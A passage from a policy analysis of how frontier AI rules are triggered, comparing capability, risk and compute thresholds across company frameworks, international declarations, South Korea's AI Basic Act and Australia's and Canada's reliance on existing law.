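GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also thinks that whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. This assessment is fair to Anthropic, but the change also points to a serious weakness in voluntary if-then commitments, since the company that published the first one concluded that it could not promise to apply the strictest parts on its own.

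The thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic issued four further versions between April and July 2026, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision is sensible while the science is changing, but it would be harder if the thresholds were in a statute. That is one reason a legislature might leave them to a regulator.

### How much risk, and how much capability

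A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold describes the likelihood and severity of harm that people are prepared to accept. A risk threshold could, for instance, require that an AI system raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

Other industries already use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

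The same capability can carry very different risks. A model that can design viruses is less dangerous if ten vetted laboratories have access to it than if anyone can download it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds alone may miss such differences in how people will use a system. Supporters of use-based tiers make much the same point about ordinary software.

In principle, a government could start by setting a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept. It would then build a risk model, which maps the steps by which a capability leads to harm, and use it to estimate which capabilities would push the risk over that threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities would become the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

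Suppose, for illustration, that a government will accept at most an extra 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a novice makes a dangerous pathogen. Suppose also that 20 novices try each year and that practically none would succeed without AI. If all 20 use the model, it can raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.0001 ÷ 20, or 5 in a million, to stay within that limit. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get the model's help, the limit for a person who gets past them is 100 times higher, or 1 in 2,000.

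Both limits are easy to calculate, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody has reliable figures for how many people try each year, and if the number is 200 instead of 20, both limits fall to a tenth of their previous level. A trial the size of the laboratory study of novices also couldn't detect a change of a few in a million. Aviation regulators have long records of flights and failures, while developers of frontier models have little history to go on and may face new kinds of failure.

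Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They worry that a strict numerical limit on risk would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improved. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are more closely tied to danger than training compute is and easier to measure than risk.

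The Forum also describes an approach that Meta published in February 2025. Meta starts with outcomes it considers intolerable and writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about. It then tests whether the model would uniquely enable the scenario. A model that only repeats what a search engine can find would pass, even if its answers looked alarming. But if two companies release equally dangerous models, each could argue that its own doesn't uniquely enable the harm because the other's makes the same harm possible.

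Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Engineers cannot determine by testing a model how great a chance of a pandemic people should accept in return for better medicines. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. This is a good argument for government involvement even if companies do excellent technical work.

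### From Seoul to Paris

Governments have taken up the idea in international texts more readily than in law. The table covers the three main ones.

| Text | Trigger | Who makes promises | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets for itself | AI companies | No penalty; possible damage to the company's reputation |
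| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | None in force; the leaders suggest that states should meet when models cross thresholds | No company; the leaders ask companies, governments and UN members to act | No penalty, and no specific duty to break |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None; the promises cover "frontier models", with no definition or threshold | Governments and companies, each for its own part | No penalty; national law may apply separately |

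The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu and Canada's Cohere among the original group. The original sixteen included no company from Japan, Singapore, India, Vietnam or Australia.

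The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these by capability, estimated risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other relevant factors. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not mitigate its risks. This is a full if-then commitment that includes the possibility of stopping, but each company decides what triggers it.

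Governments made a parallel promise in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Australia and Canada were among its signatories, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers intended to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards. Agreed thresholds would have given companies a common standard. More than two years later, the Call for Control referred to capability thresholds but did not name one.

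There was already reason to doubt how much voluntary promises would achieve. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their systems for testing before release, but they faced no penalty for delay. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute pre-release access.

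Of the three texts, the Call for Control of 21 September 2026 is the most explicit about capability. Its signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

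The Call is good evidence that its signatories accept the reasoning behind capability triggers, but it does not create a capability-triggered obligation. The leaders want testing to be mandatory, but they address the request to companies and do not promise to legislate for it at home. If a model crossed a threshold, states would meet. They might then decide that the developer must add a safeguard, stop work or take a similar step, but no such requirement would be automatic.

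Anthony Albanese signed the statement for Australia, Mark Carney for Canada and Lawrence Wong for Singapore. The list on the Finnish president's website has leaders or ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. South Korea, Japan, China, India and Vietnam are not on it. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. Most of the largest developers are therefore based in countries that had not signed. The statement remains open to other leaders.

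Three of the absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, appear on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. The official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, not including Japan, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared the next day, lists nine governments, including Japan, but omits Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes its list as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which probably explains the extra governments on the Dutch list but not the absence of Sakana AI.

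Of the eight governments, only Canada's has signed both the Call and the Declaration. Cohere, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also signed both. Australia, Singapore, South Korea, China, India and Vietnam have signed neither.

The wording also differs slightly between versions. The host's text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas where participants agreed they urgently needed results. The Dutch version includes it too, but the Canadian one does not. Canada posted its version first, so it may have used an earlier draft.

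Developers promise more in the Declaration than in the Call. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment covers the period before release, which Canada's bill would have left out. The participants single out loss of control and cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the dangers that most worry supporters of capability triggers.

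However, nothing in the Declaration depends on a measured ability. The developers do not say which test result would lead them to shut down a model. They support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already gives outsiders little access could argue that it was meeting its commitment.

The participants also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country, and where the authorities have set no standards for frontier models, it requires nothing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. A Global News headline, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, raised the same doubt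 about Canada's signature. Several governments have thus endorsed more abroad than they have enacted at home, for reasons that differ by country.

### Who marks the test

Critics of capability thresholds object that the company that wants to sell a model also writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At each stage it can make a convenient choice without openly breaking a promise. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category of danger and Anthropic softened its promise to hold back, and neither needed anyone's permission.

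Supporters reply that a published threshold is still much better than a private decision. Outsiders knew about OpenAI's change because the earlier version was public, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing what changed in most new versions. A written threshold also gives employees something definite to cite when they think a release is too risky. Without the frameworks, the same companies would have made the same decisions with less explanation.

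This reply is right about disclosure, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. External review can help, and Anthropic's current policy has rules on how to select reviewers, when they do their work and what access they get. But the company also wrote those rules, so a government that wants reliable outside checks would probably have to give reviewers a legal right of access. Without that right, reviewers may not get access, as when three developers had not opened their models to the British institute by April 2024.

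A better reply is that the objection applies to self-regulation, not to capability triggers in general. A legislature could require developers to test their models against thresholds set by a regulator, and let an AI safety institute repeat the tests. Mandatory testing would also stop developers from avoiding a duty by not looking for the dangerous ability that triggers it. The regulator would still depend on developers for much of its information, as aircraft and medicine regulators depend on manufacturers.

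Some laws have partly adopted this approach. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California lets developers choose their own thresholds but can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. The fines make a company's commitments enforceable but no stricter, and they may encourage a cautious company to promise less. OpenAI now explains how it meets the Californian and European requirements in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them.

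Even these laws can cover a developer before anyone has tested its model's capabilities. Coverage under SB 53 depends on training compute and revenue. The EU's legal test is closer to capability, since it depends on whether a general-purpose model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the EU presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

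## The case for a compute threshold: South Korea's law

Under the European Union's presumption, regulators do not have to test a model to know whether its developer owes any duties. That convenience is the main argument for using training compute as a trigger. Developers can count compute early, and few companies can afford to use much of it, so a threshold gives regulators a short list of models to examine more closely. The argument does not assume that using a lot of compute is dangerous in itself.

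South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines a compute threshold with use-based duties. It also includes duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

### What a regulator gains by counting

A developer decides how big a model to build and how much text to train it on before reserving the computers. It can therefore estimate well in advance whether the model will pass a compute threshold, and it can start assessing risks before it has a finished model to test.

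Counting compute also takes less specialist judgement than testing capabilities. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the law firm Baker Botts' guide to the ministry's September 2025 drafts, mentions three ways to do it, using theoretical estimates, statistical estimates or hardware logs. A regulator could compare a theoretical estimate with the logs, so a developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both. Biologists have no comparable way to check a disputed test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

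A high threshold also excludes most companies because it is expensive to reach. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and a training run achieves 40% of that, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for more than nine months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million before salaries, data or failed experiments. A university laboratory or a start-up that adapts other companies' models can be confident that it is far below the threshold.

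That confidence will fade as chips improve. If the price of computing halved, reaching the threshold would cost half as much, and more companies would cross it even if it stayed the same. Because South Korea's threshold is in a decree, the executive can raise it without going back to the legislature.

The third argument is that compute works as a first filter. A developer whose harmless model is flagged has to do some unnecessary paperwork, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, officials may not look at it at all. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold fairly low, attach only modest duties such as assessment and reporting, and save the expensive safeguards for models that turn out to need them. The argument depends on compute having some connection with danger, which critics dispute.

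### The arithmetic

A common estimate of the compute in a training run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to correct the parameters.

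Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶. Training the same model on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction, so a model with a very large total can still fall below the threshold. The formula also covers only the training included in the token count. Further training on worked examples or the model's own practice answers takes more compute. The Korean threshold is cumulative, so all stages count toward it, and a developer can't stay below it by splitting training into smaller runs.

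### Three tracks in one Act

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to a ZDNet Korea report on later work to amend it (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). Much of the law supports the industry. KLRI (2026), which translates Korean statutes into English, lists seventeen articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, including data centres, start-ups and support for small firms. Companies' main duties are in Articles 31 to 36.

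These duties form three tracks, as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, covering high-impact AI, the most advanced systems and transparency. They apply to developers and deployers but not to users, whom the Act defines as those who receive AI products or services. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide to the Act and its final decree by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, points out that one company can be in several categories at once. A firm that builds its own generative model and uses it to offer loan screening is both a developer and a deployer, and its service is both generative and high-impact.

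**High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35).** A system is high-impact if companies use it in a listed field and it may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. According to Baker Botts, the fields in the ministry's draft guideline include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, criminal investigation, recruitment, loan screening, transport, public services and schools. The list resembles Canada's seven classes, although Canada's employment class also covered pay, promotion and dismissal.

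Under Article 33, a company must check before it offers a product whether the product is high-impact, and it can ask the science minister to confirm the answer. If the product is high-impact, Article 34 requires the company to have:

- a plan for managing risks;
- a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- measures to protect users;
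- human supervision of the system;
- records of all this, which it must keep for five years.

The company must also publish the main points of its plans and the name and contact details of the person in charge of supervision, but it can leave out trade secrets. Article 35 also covers the system's effect on fundamental rights, but companies only have to make an effort to assess it. As an incentive, government agencies give priority to products that have been assessed.

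**Transparency (Article 31).** Companies that offer generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it. They must also mark generative AI output. A watermark that only a machine can read may be enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. Some or all of these duties do not apply if the use of AI is obvious or the company uses the system only for internal business.

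The safety track (Article 32) applies to high-performance AI above a compute threshold, and is the part of the Act most relevant to frontier models.

### What brings a system under Article 32

Training compute alone does not suffice. Under the final decree, a system must meet three conditions together:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
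- it poses a risk of widespread and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Some summaries give only the first condition. The law firm Cooley, relying on the ministry's earlier notice of the planned decree, described every system with that much training compute as high-performance AI. Shin & Kim list all three conditions for the final decree. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also lists all three, although one loosely worded sentence in its submission implies that compute is enough. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), another ZDNet Korea article, stated explicitly in November 2026 that a system must meet all three.

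The extra conditions make the rule more precise and harder to administer. They exempt a very large model that poses no serious risk. But a regulator can't use hardware logs to decide what counts as "most advanced" or "widespread and significant", so the rule still requires some of the judgement that a compute count was supposed to avoid. The second condition is also relative, so a system could arguably fall outside Article 32 once competitors build more advanced ones, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

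A company whose system meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The September 2025 draft of the ministry's notice on Article 32 would have required the first submission within three months of confirmation, one each year after that, and another within a month of any material change or new risk.

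These duties are much less specific than the developers' own if-then commitments. Article 32 does not specify any dangerous abilities, and the developer must submit results to the minister but does not need permission to release the system. A company could report that its model gives novices real help with a pathogen, describe the filters it has added, and leave the ministry to decide whether to object. The Act provides for an AI safety institute, which according to Cooley will evaluate risks and develop standards, but under Article 32 companies submit their own results.

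The Act may also leave a gap in coverage before a model is released. It defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so a company that trained a powerful model and kept it for internal use could argue that it had not provided anything yet, even though Article 32 is supposed to cover the whole life of the system.

### Who counts as the developer

The ministry consulted on a new draft of the notice in August 2026. The draft would apply Article 32 to the developer of a covered system and to any company whose "substantial modification" turns an uncovered system into a covered one. Computation used for data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) would count towards the total. Companies could leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to the system's abilities.

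BSA objects that the draft defines neither "substantial modification" nor "substantial contribution". It also describes a case in which a developer stops training a model just short of the threshold and a customer's fine-tuning pushes it over. The customer would have to assess risks from the original training without seeing the training data or test results, while the original developer would have no obligations under Article 32.

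This case should be rare. After training on 30 trillion tokens, the 400-billion-parameter model is still 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP below the 10²⁶ threshold. A customer that fine-tuned all its parameters on a billion tokens would add 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so reaching the threshold would take nearly 12,000 such rounds. A company that closed the gap in a single round would need almost 12 trillion more tokens, and would itself be training on the scale of a major developer. But a developer might deliberately stop just below the threshold, and an ordinary customer could then cross it by accident.

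The exclusion for computation that contributes little is a bigger worry. Leaving out a failed run that engineers threw away is reasonable. But a developer at 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could avoid Article 32 by persuading the ministry that just under 5% of its compute made no real difference, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

BSA also wants the ministry to say whether the duties apply to models or to systems, and it prefers models. That makes sense for a trigger based on training, because the compute is used to train the model, which may then be part of hundreds of products, including translation apps and chatbots. It would also suit dangers such as help with pathogens, which are present in every product that uses the model without good filters.

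### The three tasks under Korean law

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model is the one that writes advertisements, screens job applicants and could help someone make a pathogen. Suppose also that it has the same abilities whether its developer trains it on 30 trillion or 50 trillion tokens. The second assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, but it isolates the effect of the threshold.

| Task | Transparency (Article 31) | High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) | Safety (Article 32), 30 trillion tokens | Safety (Article 32), 50 trillion tokens |
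|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | Notice to users and a mark on the output | None | None | Nothing specific to advertising |
| Job screening | Notice to users | Risk plan, explanations, user protection, supervision and records | None | Developer considers unfair screening if it amounts to a widespread and significant risk |
| Help with a pathogen | Notice and a mark, which do not prevent misuse | None, because no listed field covers it | None | Developer assesses and reduces the risk and reports to the minister, if the system meets the other two conditions |

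The pathogen row shows the main weakness of any compute trigger. The developer probably has a duty under the Act to deal with the danger if it trains the model on 50 trillion tokens, but has no such duty if it trains on 30 trillion. Without Article 32, though, the Act would not address the danger in either case, because its high-impact track depends on a list of fields, as Canada's amendments did.

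An employer that buys a finished job-screening service appears to be a user under the Act, so the duties would fall on the supplier. The position of an employer that builds its own screening tool from the model is less clear. It is not obviously providing a service to anyone, and the exception for internal business use may relieve it of the duty to give notice. Canada's directive, by contrast, puts the duties on the department that makes the decision. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers clearly, and to limit "user" to the person who receives the final product, excluding businesses that build AI into their own services.

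### Small fines and a long grace period

The ministry can order a company to correct a breach, and according to Cooley it can suspend a service that threatens safety. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. A company can be fined if it fails to tell users about the AI, fails to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or ignores a corrective order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a company that breaches the high-impact rules can be fined only if it then fails to follow a corrective order from the ministry.

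These sums are trivial for a frontier developer. On the assumptions above, the maximum fine is about 0.015% of the cost of renting the chips for a training run at the threshold. California's maximum fine of $1 million is nearly 50 times Korea's. An order to suspend a service would hurt far more than a fine, at least for a company with many Korean customers.

Even the small fines are on hold until at least 22 January 2027, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for fines and investigations when the Act took effect. Shin & Kim say that the ministry will investigate during this period only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, officials said they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions. The Act's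 duties already apply. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product in South Korea.

The Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these tests:

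- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, about $681 million;
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won, about $6.8 million;
- it had more than a million Korean users a day, on average, in the last three months of the previous year;
- it has already received a fine for violating a corrective order.

The representative submits the Article 32 results, asks the minister to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and supports the company's work on the high-impact duties. This part of the law uses the developer's size as a trigger only so that officials have someone to contact. A large company does not fall under Article 32 merely because it has a representative.

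### Has any model reached the threshold?

In September 2025, four months before Article 32 took effect, the government held that no Korean or foreign model met the article's 10²⁶ standard, though it expected such models soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. Neither BSA's submission of August 2026 nor 김's account of Article 32 in November names a model that the article covers.

Outsiders can't use the formula to determine which systems the law covers, because developers of the leading closed models generally keep their parameter and token counts secret. Even if developers published those counts, outsiders still wouldn't know whether a system met the decree's second and third conditions. A public list of covered systems would help customers, researchers and any company considering fine-tuning a model close to the threshold.

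### Too blunt, or too weak to matter

Some critics think the Act's triggers apply to the wrong things. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, criticizes "blunt regulatory triggers" and a definition of AI so broad that it covers systems that raise no new problems. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), a Korean-language paper for ITIF, 김 and 오마르 group compute thresholds with labelling rules and high-impact designations. They argue that these duties focus on process and reporting, and are likely to add paperwork without making companies truly accountable.

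The complaint about paperwork partly applies to Article 32, since a developer could submit complete results for a model with poor safeguards. But the ministry would at least know that the model existed and what its developer thought the risks were. That is useful for a filter, provided that ministry staff read the submissions and can act on them.

BSA's objections to the August draft are more practical. The draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, send an initial response report within seven days and submit final results within 15 days. BSA says that California generally allows 15 days for a first report and requires one within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA also doubts that a company could find the cause, measure the harm and plan how to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

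The 24-hour report seems less onerous than BSA suggests, because at that point the company only has to say that an incident has occurred. BSA's objection to the definition is stronger. An incident includes any malfunction that turns a risk to someone's life, body or fundamental rights into actual harm, and the fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. Companies might report every minor error, or assess fewer risks to have less to report.

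Other critics say the law is too weak. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* summarises complaints that the definition of high-impact AI is too narrow and that the penalties come too late. The Act let the government add fields by decree, but the draft decree added none, and the critics cite surveillance AI as one omission.

Companies and their critics agree that the definition of high-impact AI is vague. Financial News (2026) quotes Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University and president of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association: "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation." Choi's leading example was this definition.

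The ministry gave neither side much of what it wanted. BSA (2025) had asked it to suspend companies' obligations. As Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, the ministry refused and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines. The ministry could then say that the duties were in force while companies learned how to meet them. This does not answer the critics who wanted wider coverage, and without fines, a company that intends to ignore the law has little more reason to comply than if its obligations had been suspended.

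The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has since argued for developing AI responsibly rather than slowing down, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). The same September report describes work on a revised guideline with more concrete criteria for high-impact AI.

### Amendments in 2026

The amendments that took effect during 2026 were mostly about promoting AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the National Assembly passed changes to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act was in force. Some took effect with it in January, including a reorganisation of the national AI strategy committee. The rest followed on 21 July, together with changes to the decree. They encourage public bodies to buy AI products and widen the groups that the state should help to use AI, such as job seekers and farmers. BSA and 김 describe the same three conditions in Article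 32 in August and November, so the amendments did not change them.

Larger changes may follow. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of about 50 people from universities, industry and civil society to review the Act. According to BSA, a participant, the group will probably consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems, and who should bear the duty. BSA wanted the ministry to delay the notice until the group had finished. In September a smaller team began drafting the wording, and 이 reports that the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter. Where members disagreed sharply, the team was considering writing two versions of the same article.

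Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would extend the high-impact track to software that assigns work or manages staff after hiring, which would bring it closer to Canada's employment class. Another, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law lacks a proper system for high-risk models. Designating models by the danger they pose would be closer to a capability trigger than anything now in the Act, and it could cover the pathogen model trained on 30 trillion tokens.

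The government's general policy makes new duties less likely. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing separate ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Members of the current assembly had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's full four years. The committee wants to clarify existing standards for companies rather than add to them. But it promised to legislate quickly where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law can't easily deal with.

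Ten days later, at an event in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear which companies owed which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang also criticised the lack of procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

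## The case for existing law: Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada both drafted general duties for AI, but neither enacted them. Their governments now rely mainly on laws that predate generative AI, such as privacy, consumer and workplace law. They are also adding narrower rules for particular harms and funding public institutes to study the most advanced models.

### Why add no general AI statute

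Most legal duties apply whatever technology a company uses. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a language model made the choice. Likewise, a shop may not use a chatbot to mislead customers. A general AI statute would mostly repeat such duties, and companies would have to work out how the old and new rules fit together.

The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) describes the country's laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral". It cites a Treasury review of consumer law, which found that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones and suggested only minor clarifications.

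Existing regulators also know their fields. Australia's medicines regulator already oversees AI in medical device software, and its financial regulators give banks and insurers guidance on AI. Supporters of existing law would let each regulator decide whether its field needs anything new. Those who favor use-based tiers also value this expertise, but they want common AI duties on top of each regulator's own rules.

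Legislators can then fill gaps one at a time. Australia has made non-consensual deepfake material a crime and uses enforceable industry codes against some online harms. It has also refused to create a copyright exception for text and data mining, which could have let developers train models on protected works without permission. None of these decisions had to wait for the others. Canada's Bill C-27, by contrast, combined AIDA with a new privacy law, so the privacy reform also failed when the bill died after two and a half years.

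Frontier models are harder to handle under existing law, because a government might discover a gap only through an epidemic or a major cyberattack. The usual answer is an AI safety institute that tests advanced models and warns ministers when the law needs to change. The government imposes new duties only when it has evidence that it needs them.

The main weakness of this approach is timing, because much of existing law responds only after someone has suffered harm. It also usually binds the organisation closest to the victim. The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) points out that Australia has few rules on the development of AI, although it has them for gene and nuclear technologies. The Government of Canada (2026) made a similar argument for its chatbot bill, saying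 that laws exist to respond once harm has happened but that very little requires online services to prevent it. Compensation can help a rejected applicant, but it is worth much less after the release of a pathogen.

### Australia's 2024 proposals

When the Australian department published its paper in September 2024, it wanted new duties. It wrote that consultations had shown the regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and that voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. It proposed ten mandatory guardrails, under which developers and deployers would have to:

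1. publish an accountability process, including who is responsible for what;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use;
5. make sure that people can control the system or intervene;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. let people affected by a system challenge its use or results;
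8. share information about data, models and systems with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. assess and certify their compliance.

A system could come under these guardrails in two ways. The first depended on its intended or foreseeable use. Canada had listed seven classes of use, but the Australian department preferred principles. Under these, an organisation would consider the risks to people's rights, health and safety, and legal position, to particular groups, and to society as a whole, along with how severe and widespread the harm might be.

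For example, a service that scanned CVs to decide who was suitable for a job would be high-risk. A rostering system could be high-risk if it ignored an employee's caring duties, while software that filled in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. Principles make it easier to exclude harmless uses, such as the appointment scheduling that Canada's health care class would have covered. But each company would have to judge its own use, and two companies with the same software could reach different answers. The department asked the public whether a list would be clearer.

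The paper defined a deployer as anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including internally. An employer that used AI to screen its own applicants would therefore probably have had duties. It is less clear whether such an employer has duties under South Korea's Act.

The second route covered general-purpose models. The department reasoned that nobody could foresee all their uses and misuses, and that by the time a risk became foreseeable it might be too late to prevent it. It introduced the category as covering only advanced, highly capable models, but its proposed definition, adapted from Canada's amendments, included any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to every such model.

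This definition concerns what a model can do, but only whether it can do many things, so like Canada's, it would have covered both modest chatbots and frontier models. The paper did not propose a capability threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or any other specified danger.

The department did consider a narrower trigger, asking whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models and, if not, how to decide which ones are high-risk. The options included the same principles as for other systems, advice from a scientific panel or the government, and "technical capability such as FLOPS", with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as possible thresholds. The EU uses the lower threshold, and South Korea now uses the higher one. The quoted wording treats training compute as if it were capability. The department also asked whether lower-risk general-purpose models should have different guardrails.

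Under the second guardrail, an organisation that found severe enough risks might have to reconsider deploying the system. This resembles the last step of an if-then commitment, but the paper did not say how severe the risks would have to be.

The department offered three ways to write the guardrails into law. Parliament could add them to existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law and amend other laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. Under the first option, Australia could have relied on its existing laws and still made the guardrails mandatory.

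### The National AI Plan

The government chose none of the three. It released its plan on 2 December 2025 with a joint statement by Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) quotes them as saying that established laws would remain the "foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". The plan's chapter on safety does not mention the ten guardrails. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a law firm's guide for business leaders, says that Australia will have no standalone AI Act and will not mandate the guardrails.

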